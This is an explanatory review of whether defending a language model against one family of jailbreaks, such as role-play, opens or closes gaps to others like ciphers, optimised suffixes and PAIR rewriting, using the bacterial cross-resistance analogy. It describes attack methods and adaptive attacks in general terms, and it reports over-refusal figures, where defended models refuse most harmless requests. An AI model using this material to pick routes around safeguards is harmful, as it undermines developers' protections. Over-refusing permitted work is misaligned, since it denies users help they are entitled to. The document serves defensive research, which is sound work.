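# Whether defending a language model against one kind of jailbreak weakens it against others

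## What would it mean for a jailbreak defence to create a new blind spot?

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a transformation. The attacker rewrites a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and succeeds if the response to the rewritten version fulfils the original request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. The number of tries matters because an attacker with a hundred will usually do better than an attacker with one.

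Jailbreaking has become harder, though more so for some models than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found vulnerabilities in every system it examined, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Two of the four, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every attack in the test, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

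Some of the improvement probably comes from companies fixing the weaknesses that AISI's testers report to them. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," one of the testers, Xander Davies, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Such a fix is a patch, meaning a change to a model or its filters in response to a particular attack or group of attacks. The developer can check fairly easily whether a patch stops the attack that prompted it, but that check doesn't measure how the patch affects the model's resistance to other attacks.

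### Attacks and defences

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that work the same way. In role-play, the attacker wraps the request in a story or persona that makes answering seem acceptable. Disguised text hides the request in a cipher, computer code or a less common language. Optimised suffixes are strings of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that a search algorithm adjusts until the model complies. Gradual multi-turn persuasion spreads the request over a conversation in which each message goes slightly further than the last. Some attackers have another language model write and revise the prompts.

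Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attacks into seven families. Many attacks combine several methods, so they classify each one by its dominant method, and other researchers would group them differently. Any claim that a patch has affected another family therefore depends on how the attacks were sorted. The same general improvement will look like protection spreading between families if the families are narrow, and like a patch working as intended if they are broad.

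Defences differ in where they act. Safety training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using examples of harmful requests and the responses they should get. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the main model's input or output. Prompt changes alter the text the model reads, for instance by adding a safety reminder or paraphrasing the user's message. Other defences use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The defender monitors them for signs of an attack or shifts them towards refusal.

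All of these can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Developers train guard models on known attacks, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) names coverage as their main limitation, since nobody can list every jailbreak in advance. Widening that coverage may make the models refuse more harmless questions. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with its own tests, reports an extreme case. A defence named Prompt Guard cut the success of nine jailbreaks to zero on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, but it also refused all 250 harmless questions in the test set.

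### Four explanations for one incident

Suppose a developer patches a model against role-play jailbreaks, and a month later people are using ciphers to get harmful answers from it. The patch may have created a new blind spot, but three other explanations fit the same facts.

The ciphers may have worked just as well before the patch. If so, they are a residual gap, a weakness that existed before the patch and remains after it. Residual gaps can be large. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with and without Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. Without the guard, an optimisation attack worked on 97% of requests, and an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request worked on 37%. Adding the guard stopped all of the optimisation attack's successes but none of the rewriting attack's. A tester who tried the rewriting attack only after installing the guard could easily conclude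 that the guard had caused the weakness.

Attackers may also have switched methods. Perhaps ciphers always worked, but few people used them because role-play was easier. Once the patch blocks role-play, attackers turn to ciphers, and the developer's log shows more cipher attacks even though the model handles them exactly as it did before the patch.

Or the model may once have had protection against ciphers and lost it when the developer added a later patch through training. This loss is called forgetting.

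The remaining explanation is that the role-play patch itself made cipher jailbreaks succeed more often. A patch that raises the success rate of another family of jailbreaks has created an induced weakness, and only this is a new blind spot in the strict sense. The opposite effect is cross-protection, in which a patch against one family also lowers the success rate of another.

Of the four, only an induced weakness is caused by the patch itself, which clearly doesn't cause a residual gap or a change of route. Forgetting is a closer case, because the later training does destroy something. But the damage comes from retraining weights that carried the older protection, and training on an unrelated subject might have done as much damage. Forgetting and induced weakness can look identical in a simple before-and-after test, so separating them requires a control. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, a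 study of how a defence against one risk changes a model's other risks, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) ran such a control on four cases in which another risk had risen. They gave the models a matching amount of harmless fine-tuning (further training) instead of the defence. The other risk did not rise, so further training alone could not fully explain the original increase.

Whether a defence can induce a weakness also depends on its type. A filter that only blocks can remove harmful answers but cannot add any, so if the model behind it stays the same, the filter may leave a residual gap but cannot induce a weakness. Safety training, prompt changes, interventions on activations and filters that rewrite answers all change what the model or the system produces, so they could induce one.

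Several of these things can happen at once. In Meng and colleagues' threat model, attackers look for whatever risk the defence has amplified and exploit it, rather than trying to break the defence directly. They change route to reach a weakness that the defence induced.

### Putting a number on the side effect

These cases can have the same average attack success rate, so a developer who knows only the average can't tell which attacks a model needs patching against. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, had almost the same average, at 23.2% and 23.6%. An attack that mutates ready-made templates succeeded 1% of the time on Claude and 64% on Gemini, while ciphers succeeded 42.5% of the time on Claude and 15.5% on Gemini.

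A vulnerability profile lists a model's attack success rate for each jailbreak family separately, as a vector (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) with one entry for each of n families. Meng and colleagues similarly write a model's risks as a vector, treat a defence as an operation that turns one model into another, and compare each entry before and after. If a risk that the defence did not target rises significantly, they call the result a conflict, and if it falls, a synergy. Their entries measure safety, fairness and privacy rather than jailbreak families, so their method applies to jailbreaks more easily than their results do.

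Microbiologists had a formula for this earlier. Maltas and Wood (2019), in *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies*, bred bacteria that resisted one antibiotic and then measured the dose of each of 15 antibiotics that it took to halve their growth. They divided that dose by the dose for the original strain and took the logarithm to base 2. The list of results for one strain is its collateral sensitivity profile. The equivalent for a patch is:

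side effect on family j = log₂(success after the patch / success before the patch)

Zero means no change, +1 means that the attack now works twice as often, and −1 means half as often. A negative number means that the model has become stronger against that attack. Maltas and Wood's microbiology measure has the opposite sign, so a negative number there means that the bacterium has become weaker, because a smaller dose is enough.

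Take an invented model that faces three families, and a developer who patches it against family A.

| Family | Success before | Success after | log₂(after / before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 40% | 5% | −3.0 |
| B | 30% | 15% | −1.0 |
| C | 20% | 32% | +0.7 |
| Average | 30% | 17.3% | |

The model is now better protected against B, which the developer did not aim for, but more vulnerable to C. The average success rate has fallen by more than two-fifths, but an attacker who can choose among the three will now use C and succeed 32% of the time. Before the patch, the same attacker would have used A and succeeded 40% of the time, so the success rate of the best available attack has fallen by only a fifth. Of the 32%, 20 points are a residual gap and the patch added the other 12. If the patch had not affected C, the attacker's best option would succeed 20% of the time.

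The average also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If eight of every ten attacks come from family A and one each from B and C, the average drops from 37% to 8.7%. If eight of every ten come from C instead, the same patch on the same model raises the average from 23% to 27.6% and appears to have done harm overall. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which breaks down one defence's results across 23 attack conditions, argues for reporting by family partly because an average mixes the quality of the defence with the composition of the test.

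The formula gives a rise from 1% to 2% the same +1 as a rise from 40% to 80%, though the two should not be treated alike. It also fails when an attack never worked on the undefended model, because the ratio then requires dividing by zero. This is fairly common. One of the nine attacks that Mia and colleagues tried on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never succeeded. Studies should therefore report the raw percentages and the number of prompts alongside the logarithms. Mia and colleagues used 50 prompts for each attack, so a difference of two percentage points comes from a single answer.

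One of their larger differences is harder to dismiss. Aligner, a separate model that revises unsafe answers, cut the average success rate of the nine jailbreaks on Llama from 34% to 4.2%, but the success rate of harmful requests made without a jailbreak rose from 2.5% to 23.8%. The choice of entries therefore matters too, because a profile made up only of jailbreak families would not include this increase.

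### Two ways to read the comparison with bacteria

Bacteria that become resistant to one drug can also become resistant to another, which is called cross-resistance, or more susceptible to it, which is called collateral sensitivity. Both can occur in the same experiment, and Wang, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Collateral sensitivity and cross-resistance in six species of bacteria*, measured both with a log ratio much like that of Maltas and Wood. Applied to jailbreaks, the terms can mean two different things, depending on whether the model or the attacker is compared to the bacterium.

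If the model is the bacterium and the attacks are the drugs, then a patch is resistance that the model acquires, cross-protection corresponds to cross-resistance, and induced weakness corresponds to collateral sensitivity. Roemhild and Andersson (2021), in *Mechanisms and therapeutic potential of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics*, explain why doctors might hope for collateral sensitivity: if resistance to one drug leaves a bacterium more exposed to another, using the two together or in turn could slow the evolution of resistance. They add that the idea still lacked clinical testing. A developer, however, fears the same effect because they want the model to withstand attacks. This reading suits the questions of whether protection spreads between families of attack, whether and why a defence can weaken a model elsewhere, whether old protections survive new patches, and how a developer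 could find out.

Now suppose that the attackers are the bacteria and the defences are the drugs. This reading fits the co-evolution of attackers and defenders that Davies (2025) stresses in *State of Jailbreaks*. The resistant strain is an adaptive attack, one that somebody designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence it faces. The developer, like a doctor, would welcome collateral sensitivity, because an attack changed to get past one defence would then do worse against another. The developer would also want to know whether stacking or rotating defences helps. Stacking means running several defences together, so that an attack must pass all of them, like a combination of drugs. Rotation means changing which defence is active, on a schedule or at random, like switching a patient from drug to drug.

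Neither version fits closely. Bacteria meet a drug with whatever mutations they happen to have, whereas attackers study a defence, plan around it and publish what they learn. Of the 34 attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey, 28 have public code. Bacteria share what helps them too, by passing resistance genes to one another. For anyone hoping to exploit collateral sensitivity among attackers, a bigger difference is that an attacker who has worked out how to beat a new defence still has the old attack. A mutation that helps a bacterium against one drug can hurt it against another, because the same cell has to live with both effects.

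Training also differs from natural selection in how much the developer controls. Roemhild and Andersson describe pairs of antibiotics for which repeated runs of the same experiment gave anything from strong collateral sensitivity to cross-resistance, and they attribute the variation to chance in which mutations arose. Training a model involves chance too, but the developer chooses the examples, can train several versions and keep the best, and can withdraw a patch that has gone wrong. Still, *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics* shows that the same pair of drugs can produce either effect, depending on how the bacterium resists. If models behave at all similarly, whether patching role-play weakens a model against ciphers would depend on how the particular patch works, and no fixed rule would hold for that pair of attacks.

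The measurements differ as well. A microbiologist measures how much drug it takes to stop growth, and the nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is how much effort or money it takes to succeed. AISI and FAR.AI measure something like that. Davies reports that the time some models resisted jailbreaks rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although testers still got through. The attack success rate within a fixed number of tries is a different measure, and a patch could lower it a great deal even if a patient attacker still succeeds eventually.

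A single detailed answer about a biological weapon could do the harm by itself, whereas a course of antibiotics can work without killing every bacterium because the immune system deals with many of the survivors. Xu and colleagues make the same point about effort, noting that the defender has to anticipate every path while the attacker has to find only one. In the invented example, an attacker who may try all three families on every request succeeds on at least 32% of requests after the patch, and on as many as 52% if the families work on different requests. Before the patch, the range was 40% to 90%. For the gravest harms, then, the weakest family matters more than the average, and a side effect's size on the log scale means little without the family's starting success rate. A rise from 1% to 4% scores +2, far more than the +0.7 for family C, but would add at most three percentage points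 to that attacker's overall success rate.

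## What do microbiologists know about cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity?

Microbiologists usually study how resistance to one antibiotic changes a bacterium's response to others by evolving resistant bacteria in the lab. They split a single strain, the ancestor, into several populations that grow separately in the same drug. Every day or so they move a small sample of each population into fresh medium, often raising the dose as the bacteria adapt. Mutations arise by chance, and those that help the bacteria grow in the drug become more common. After days or weeks, the populations can grow at doses that would have stopped the ancestor.

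The researchers then test each population against drugs it has not been exposed to. They usually measure the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration of a drug that stops growth. They grow the bacteria at a series of doses, each double the one before, and compare the population's MIC with its ancestor's. If the ancestor's MIC is 2 micrograms per millilitre and the resistant population's is 8, the population is cross-resistant to that drug. If the population's MIC is 0.5, it is collaterally sensitive. Because the doses double, the measurement is coarse, and a shift of one step can be an error. Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019), in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*, took every reading three times and estimated the error rate at 14%.

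MICs can also change for reasons unrelated to the drug. Bacteria adapt to the laboratory flask, so a careful experiment includes control populations that go through the same transfers without any antibiotic. *Prediction of antibiotic resistance by gene expression profiles* measured MICs for 25 antibiotics, and those of the control populations did not change. The harmless fine-tuning in Meng and colleagues' study was the equivalent control for language models. Resistant bacteria may also grow poorly in all conditions. Roemhild and Andersson list this as a source of false positives, since a weak strain can look sensitive to every drug.

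### The first maps

Al Mahmud and Wakeman (2024), in *Navigating collateral sensitivity*, credit Szybalski and Bryson with the first description of collateral sensitivity, in a 1952 study of *E. coli* and fifteen antibiotics. An *E. coli* strain that had become resistant to chloramphenicol had also become more sensitive to polymyxin B. Large-scale work on the effect followed only in 2013, when two groups published collateral sensitivity networks.

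Imamovic and Sommer (2013), in *Use of collateral sensitivity networks to design drug cycling protocols*, bred *E. coli* to resist 23 drugs in clinical use and found hundreds of sets of drugs that doctors might use in turn. Lázár, Singh and colleagues (2013), in *Bacterial evolution of antibiotic hypersensitivity*, ran two evolution experiments. In one, they held the dose at a level that halved the ancestor's growth and followed 240 populations for about 140 generations. In the other, they raised the dose every four days, with 96 populations for each of 12 drugs. Many of these populations ended with minimum inhibitory concentrations 20 to 328 times the original. They also measured each population's growth without drugs and counted only the sensitivities that general weakness could not explain.

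The two versions gave similar maps, with 85% of interactions in common. At least 35% of drug pairs showed collateral sensitivity in at least one direction, and in none of these pairs did both drugs attack the same part of the cell. Aminoglycosides were involved in 44% of the interactions. This class of drugs, which includes kanamycin and streptomycin, attacks the ribosome, where the cell makes its proteins. Collateral sensitivity generally lowered the second drug's MIC to between a half and a tenth of its original value.

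A year later, the same group studied cross-resistance in *Genome-wide analysis captures the determinants of the antibiotic cross-resistance interaction network* (Lázár, Nagy and colleagues, 2014). They sequenced 63 evolved lines of *E. coli* and found that different antibiotics often selected for similar genetic changes. Mutations that gave resistance also made the bacteria more sensitive to many other drugs.

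The maps don't agree very well. *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics* compares four evolution studies of *E. coli*, including all three of those above. Of the 91 drug pairs tested in at least two of the studies, the results agreed for only 30. For 56 pairs, one study reported an effect and another reported none, and for the remaining five, the studies reported opposite effects. The studies used different doses, durations and thresholds. Probably more important, each study examined only a few populations per drug, and so captured only some of the ways a bacterium can become resistant.

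### Pumps and their power supply

A bacterium can resist an antibiotic by destroying it, altering the structure the drug attacks, letting less of it in, or pumping more of it out. Changes to what enters and leaves the cell are especially likely to affect several drugs at once, and they explain some of the best-understood cases of both cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity.

Efflux pumps are proteins that carry molecules out of the cell. Many are unselective, so a single type of pump can expel drugs that have little in common. The main one in *E. coli*, AcrAB–TolC, expels both tetracycline, which acts on the ribosome, and nalidixic acid, which interferes with DNA. The protein made by a gene called *marR* normally helps limit how many pumps the cell makes. If a mutation disables *marR*, the cell makes more pumps, which lower the concentration inside it of any drug they can carry. The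 bacterium becomes resistant to all of these drugs at once, including ones it has never encountered.

The pumps' energy source explains why aminoglycoside-resistant bacteria are sensitive to other antibiotics. As a bacterium respires, it moves protons (hydrogen ions) out across its inner membrane. This makes the outside more acidic and more positively charged than the inside, so protons tend to flow back in, and the cell can use that flow to do work. Biologists call this store of energy the proton-motive force. Aminoglycosides depend on it to enter the cell, so a mutation that reduces it keeps some of the drug out. But the AcrAB–TolC pump runs on the same flow of protons, so the mutation also weakens the pump, and other antibiotics that the pump would have expelled build up inside.

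Lázár and colleagues' 2013 study supports this account. All 14 aminoglycoside-resistant strains they sequenced had at least one mutation in a gene that probably affects the proton-motive force. One of these genes, *trkH*, was mutated in 64% of the strains. It makes a protein that moves potassium and protons across the membrane. A fluorescent dye showed that the voltage across the membrane had fallen. A second dye, which efflux pumps can expel, accumulated inside the cells. This suggests that the pumps were expelling less of it, although more of it may have been getting in.

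The strains also had other mutations, about eight each in those that had faced rising doses, so the researchers put a single *trkH* mutation into ordinary *E. coli* to isolate its effect. The mutation made the bacteria mildly resistant to aminoglycosides and more sensitive to other classes of antibiotic. It also lowered the membrane voltage and left more of the dye inside the cell. The researchers then gave bacteria extra copies of the pump's genes. The extra copies brought substantial resistance to all four antibiotics tested in strains with a normal membrane voltage, but much less in strains with mutations that lower the voltage, which makes sense if the additional pumps were short of power. Weaker pumping probably doesn't explain all of the collateral sensitivity, because AcrAB does not expel about a quarter of the antibiotics that showed collateral sensitivity with aminoglycosides.

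The trade-off also doesn't always work in reverse. *Evolutionary trajectory of bacterial resistance to antibiotics and antimicrobial peptides* describes the sensitivity of aminoglycoside-resistant *E. coli* to ciprofloxacin and several other drugs as one-way. Bacteria can become resistant to drugs like ciprofloxacin by altering the enzyme the drug attacks. That doesn't change the proton-motive force, so aminoglycosides don't enter the cell more easily.

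### Disabling one gene at a time

An evolution experiment can reveal only the mutations that happen to arise. Chemical genetics avoids this limitation by disabling genes one at a time and testing each mutant against each drug. *Systematic mapping* used existing measurements of about 3,900 *E. coli* mutants, each missing one gene, in 40 antibiotics. If losing certain genes helps the bacterium cope with either of two drugs, and losing certain others makes it cope worse with either, a mutation that brings resistance to one drug will probably bring resistance to the other. If the losses that help against one drug hurt against the other, collateral sensitivity is more likely.

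The researchers turned this comparison into a score and chose its cut-offs using 206 drug pairs that earlier experiments had classified. They inferred 404 cases of cross-resistance and 267 of collateral sensitivity. They then tested 70 pairs by evolving 12 populations under each of 23 antibiotics for about 50 generations, and confirmed 64 of their inferences, including 18 of the 21 that had contradicted earlier studies.

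However, the test was generous. The researchers counted an effect as confirmed if one population out of a dozen showed it, whether resistance to the first drug affected the response to the second or the reverse. If even one population showed cross-resistance, they classed the pair as cross-resistant, whatever the others showed. The score is also based entirely on missing genes, and mutations that disable genes tend to dominate short evolution experiments, which may have helped the two methods agree. When the researchers continued the evolution to about 100 generations for 14 of the pairs, 11 matched the inferences, but collateral sensitivity had become less common.

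Pairs of drugs from the same class always showed cross-resistance. Pairs from different classes could show either cross-resistance or collateral sensitivity, and sometimes a single pair showed both. Of the 38 pairs in the evolution test whose scores indicated cross-resistance, 11 included at least one population that had become more sensitive to the second drug.

The results were most divided for tetracycline and azithromycin. Among 12 populations bred to resist tetracycline, four also became resistant to azithromycin, six became more sensitive to it and two showed no change. All four cross-resistant populations had mutations in *marR*, the gene that limits pump production. The populations with strong and lasting sensitivity had mutations in a gene that helps to build the outer surface of the cell. Bacteria with this kind of mutation resist tetracycline because they have fewer of the pores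 it enters through, but their outer membrane also becomes easier for azithromycin to cross. When the researchers deleted only the gene for the pore, the bacteria resisted tetracycline without becoming more sensitive to azithromycin, so the sensitivity depends on how the bacteria keep tetracycline out.

As most of the 12 populations grew more resistant to tetracycline, the side effect on their response to azithromycin shrank towards zero. In some populations, strains with milder side effects replaced the earlier mutants. The three populations that stayed sensitive to azithromycin had developed only low resistance to tetracycline. Two laboratories running the same experiment could therefore report different effects if they measured on different days.

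### Would it happen again?

Nichol and colleagues bred 60 populations of one *E. coli* strain to resist cefotaxime, then tested eight other drugs. With three of the eight, some populations became more resistant and others more sensitive. Cross-resistance to two of cefotaxime's close relatives was almost universal. Collateral sensitivity was rare, with an estimated probability of only 1 in 30 even for the drug where it was most common. An experiment with two populations would miss an effect that rare 93% of the time, and one with 12 would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

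Small genetic differences could decide the outcome. The researchers sequenced 12 of the populations. In one, a mutation had replaced one amino acid in a drug-destroying enzyme, and this population became more sensitive to three drugs. Four others had a different amino acid substitution at the same position, and none of them became more sensitive to those drugs.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a rare effect once and relying on it. Nichol and colleagues used a model to estimate the size of this mistake. They took measured growth rates under 15 antibiotics for *E. coli* with each of the 16 possible combinations of four mutations in one resistance gene. Each simulated population starts with none of the mutations. At each step, it gains or loses one mutation, picked at random from the changes that would improve its growth in the drug, and it stops when no single change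 would help. The final combination of mutations can depend on which mutation came first.

In simulated experiments with 15 β-lactam antibiotics, the class that includes penicillin, 28 of 225 ordered drug pairs always produced collateral sensitivity, 94 always produced cross-resistance and 88 could produce either. If a researcher ran the simulated experiment once for each drug and picked a pair that showed collateral sensitivity, that pair would have a 51% chance of showing cross-resistance on a repeat. That figure may be too pessimistic for antibiotics in general, because cross-resistance is more common within a class.

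Some effects are much more dependable. *Impaired Membrane Energetics Underlies Collateral Sensitivity to Amphenicols During Meropenem Resistance Evolution* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six *E. coli* lineages from two genetic backgrounds that had evolved resistance to meropenem. All six had become more sensitive to amphenicols, the class that includes chloramphenicol. As with the aminoglycosides, the cause was an impaired energy supply at the membrane.

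Wang and colleagues bred six species to resist each of six antibiotics, in duplicate, and tested the resulting 72 strains. Most of the collateral sensitivity they found varied from species to species, but resistance to kanamycin had more consistent effects. In five species, it brought cross-resistance to two other aminoglycosides and collateral sensitivity to amoxicillin, a β-lactam. Every kanamycin-resistant strain had a mutation in *fusA*, the gene for a protein that helps the ribosome work. Wang and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to side effects of these mutations, which leave the cell more exposed to oxidative stress and DNA damage.

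Bacteria of all six species became resistant to enrofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, partly through mutations in the same two genes, but the species differed in which other drugs they became sensitive to. The study had only two replicates for each combination of species and drug, so it gives little idea of how often the effects it found would recur.

### Whether the weakness lasts

Bacteria that are unusually sensitive to a second drug may evolve resistance to it once they are exposed. Barbosa, Römhild and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary stability of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics*, tested whether this happens in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. They took bacteria that were already resistant to one drug and hypersensitive to another, then exposed them to the second drug, raising the dose gradually so that the bacteria had a chance to adapt.

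About half the populations given streptomycin and piperacillin–tazobactam died out, whichever drug came first. Only about a tenth of those given gentamicin and carbenicillin did, and all the ones that died out had started out resistant to gentamicin. The order of these two drugs also mattered for the survivors. Bacteria switched from carbenicillin to gentamicin became resistant to gentamicin and stayed resistant to carbenicillin. Some populations switched from gentamicin to carbenicillin lost their resistance to gentamicin as they adapted to carbenicillin, but only if the researchers had stopped giving them gentamicin.

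The loss came from an interaction between old and new mutations. The original mutation alone raised the MIC of gentamicin 57-fold. Combined with one of the mutations that later helped the bacteria resist carbenicillin, it left them more sensitive to gentamicin than the strain that began the experiment. The drop was larger than tests of either mutation alone would have suggested.

Barbosa and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 14 cases of collateral sensitivity. The surviving bacteria gained resistance to the second drug in all 14 cases, but became significantly more sensitive to the first drug again in only five. Bacteria that were more sensitive to the second drug at the start gained more resistance to it. According to Wang and colleagues, collateral sensitivity also usually disappears once bacteria have grown for some time without the drug that produced it.

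### What shows up in patients

Researchers can rarely compare a patient's bacteria with their ancestor, because nobody knows exactly which strain they descended from. Tandar, Zwep and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical prevalence of collateral sensitivity*, instead looked for patterns in more than five million measurements from surveillance programmes, covering 30 species and 86 antibiotics. For each species and each pair of drugs, they split the samples into groups with high and low MICs for one drug, then compared the groups' average MICs for the other.

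They tested 12,024 combinations of a species and a drug pair. In 42% of them, samples that were harder to kill with one drug were also harder to kill with the other. Only 3% showed the opposite pattern, collateral sensitivity. That is far below the 35% in Lázár and colleagues' laboratory study, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

The 42% surveillance figure probably overstates cross-resistance in the strict sense, because the method can't distinguish one mechanism that works against both drugs from separate mechanisms carried by the same bacteria. The method can also miss collateral sensitivity, which shows up only if it is consistent enough to shift the average for a whole species. If an effect follows from one resistance mechanism but most resistant bacteria use another, the average may not show it. That may be why the surveillance data show no sign of one well-known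 laboratory result, the sensitivity of ciprofloxacin-resistant *P. aeruginosa* to aminoglycosides.

Six pairs of drugs showed collateral sensitivity in four species each, the most for any pair. Three of the six involve colistin, a drug that attacks the outer membrane. In all four species, samples with a high MIC for colistin tended to have lower MICs for ampicillin, cefazolin and levofloxacin. A plausible reason, based on laboratory work, is that bacteria can escape colistin by losing part of their outer membrane, which makes it easier for other drugs to get in. But of 182 combinations of a species and a drug pair involving colistin, only six showed collateral sensitivity in both directions.

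Even a consistent effect may be too small to matter to a doctor. Fewer than half of the collateral sensitivities lowered the average MIC by at least half. Where an official susceptibility threshold existed, only 14% moved the average MIC from above the threshold to below it.

### Questions for language models

These experiments can help researchers decide what to ask about a jailbreak patch, but their percentages don't apply to language models, which have no membranes or pumps.

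The side effects of tetracycline resistance depended on how the resistance worked. If the same is true of jailbreak patches, two patches that stop equally many role-play jailbreaks might affect other kinds of jailbreak differently, so each would need its own tests.

Side effects can also be one-way, as they are for many aminoglycoside-resistant bacteria. Measuring how a patch against role-play jailbreaks affects a model's resistance to cipher jailbreaks therefore doesn't tell a developer how a cipher patch would affect its resistance to role-play. For the seven jailbreak families in Xu and colleagues' survey, there are 42 possible side effects to measure, rather than 21, because each pair has to be tested in both directions.

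The same patch may not have the same effect every time it is trained. A developer could test this by training it several times from the same starting model, with different random choices each time, and comparing the resulting vulnerability profiles. If the patch weakened the model in one run out of 30, someone who trained it once would probably miss the problem, while someone who did see it might wrongly conclude that the method always causes it. Users are affected by the profile of the model that the developer releases, but developers need repeated runs to predict what the next patch will do.

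## Does defending against one kind of jailbreak protect against others?

The most direct way to test for cross-protection is to train a defence on only one family of jailbreaks, then attack the model with every family. The results mean little without two comparisons. Running the same attacks on the undefended model shows how much of the resistance was already there, and giving the defended model harmless requests shows whether it is simply refusing everything.

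A model that refuses most requests, even harmless ones, can look well protected against many kinds of jailbreak if it is tested only on attacks. Such blanket refusal occurred when Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, fine-tuned five open models on 30 examples, half harmful requests to refuse and half harmless requests to answer. The models then rejected 96% of attacks on average, including types missing from the training data. But they gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary harmless requests, down from 99% before the fine-tuning.

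### Training on one family at a time

AttentionSwitch, the defence that Obidov and colleagues propose, adjusts a model's attention heads without changing its weights. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier words as it processes each new one. AttentionSwitch strengthens or weakens a fifth of them by multiplying each head's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5, which it recalculates at every position in the prompt. An algorithm learns which heads to pick and how to set the factors at the same time, aiming to make the model refuse the harmful examples and to keep its answers to the harmless ones unchanged. The defence needs only tens of thousands of learned numbers, in models that have billions.

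To test how far the protection extends to other attacks, the researchers trained three versions of each of the five models. Each version's training data included 15 harmful examples from a single source: requests with no jailbreak, jailbreaks written by people, or suffixes optimised by an algorithm called GCG. The researchers then tested every version on nine types of attack, with 235 new prompts for each type. The table shows how often four of those types succeeded, averaged across the five models. None of the training data included the last type, PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

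| Harmful examples used in training | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG suffixes | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 9.6% | 42.8% | 30.5% | 51.1% |
| Plain requests | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| GCG suffixes | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

This is strong evidence that defending against one kind of jailbreak protects against others. Training on human-written jailbreaks worked almost as well against GCG suffixes as training on the suffixes themselves. Training on suffixes cut the success rate of PAIR's fluent prompts from about 50% to about 8%. Across all nine attack types, the three defended versions rejected 96% to 98% of attacks, though the undefended models already rejected 71%. Blanket refusal doesn't explain the improvement, because the average refusal rate on 250 harmless questions worded to sound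 harmful rose only from about 9% to between 10% and 11%.

Six of the nine attack types are strings of text that an algorithm optimised, so the headline average mostly reflects one family of attacks. The test left out ciphers, translations into less common languages and long conversations. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and their results differed. When they were trained on GCG suffixes alone, PAIR still succeeded 17% of the time on DeepSeek 7B but only 2% of the time on Gemma 3 27B.

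Attackers also succeed more often when they know about the defence. Suffixes optimised directly against the models trained on plain requests succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 4% for suffixes prepared without the defence in mind. PAIR's success rate rose from 6% to 18% when it could use the defended model's responses to revise its prompts. The 11% and 18% rates are still far below those for the undefended models, so the defence keeps much of its cross-protection under adaptive attack.

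The result also seems fairly repeatable. The researchers trained the defence three times on a mix of all three sources, using different random seeds, and the average rejection rate barely changed. Any two runs shared about 74% of the heads they picked, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the researchers report the rejection rates from these runs only as averages over the nine attacks, so a rise for one family of attacks could cancel out a fall for another.

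### Unlearning harmful answers

Different jailbreaks for the same request tend to produce similar answers. For example, instructions for making a bomb are similar whether the user asked through a role-play or a cipher. A developer could therefore try to make the model less able to produce the answer regardless of which jailbreak is used, an approach called unlearning.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tried this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their training data contained 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, but no jailbreaks. They added 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve the models' general abilities. Then they attacked the models with 100 harmful questions that were not in the training data.

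Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using the same examples. Ordinary refusal training makes the refusal more likely. Their own method, Safe Unlearning, does this and also makes the harmful answer less likely. Circuit breakers, a method that other researchers introduced in 2024, use training to push the model's activations for harmful answers away from their original pattern while holding those for harmless text in place. Zhang and colleagues count circuit breakers as a kind of unlearning because they also make harmful answers less likely.

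These are the success rates on Llama 3.1 for the new questions. The last column shows the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound harmful.

| Training | No jailbreak | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG suffixes | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 17% | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 5.2% |
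| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% |

The first row is a control. Its models were trained on the same harmless conversations as the others, so further training alone can't account for the differences. Circuit breakers gave broad protection with very little over-refusal. Safe Unlearning did about as well against the attacks but also made Llama refuse nearly a third of the harmless questions, so some of its protection may come from refusing more often in general. Over-refusal on Mistral was much lower, at 7%.

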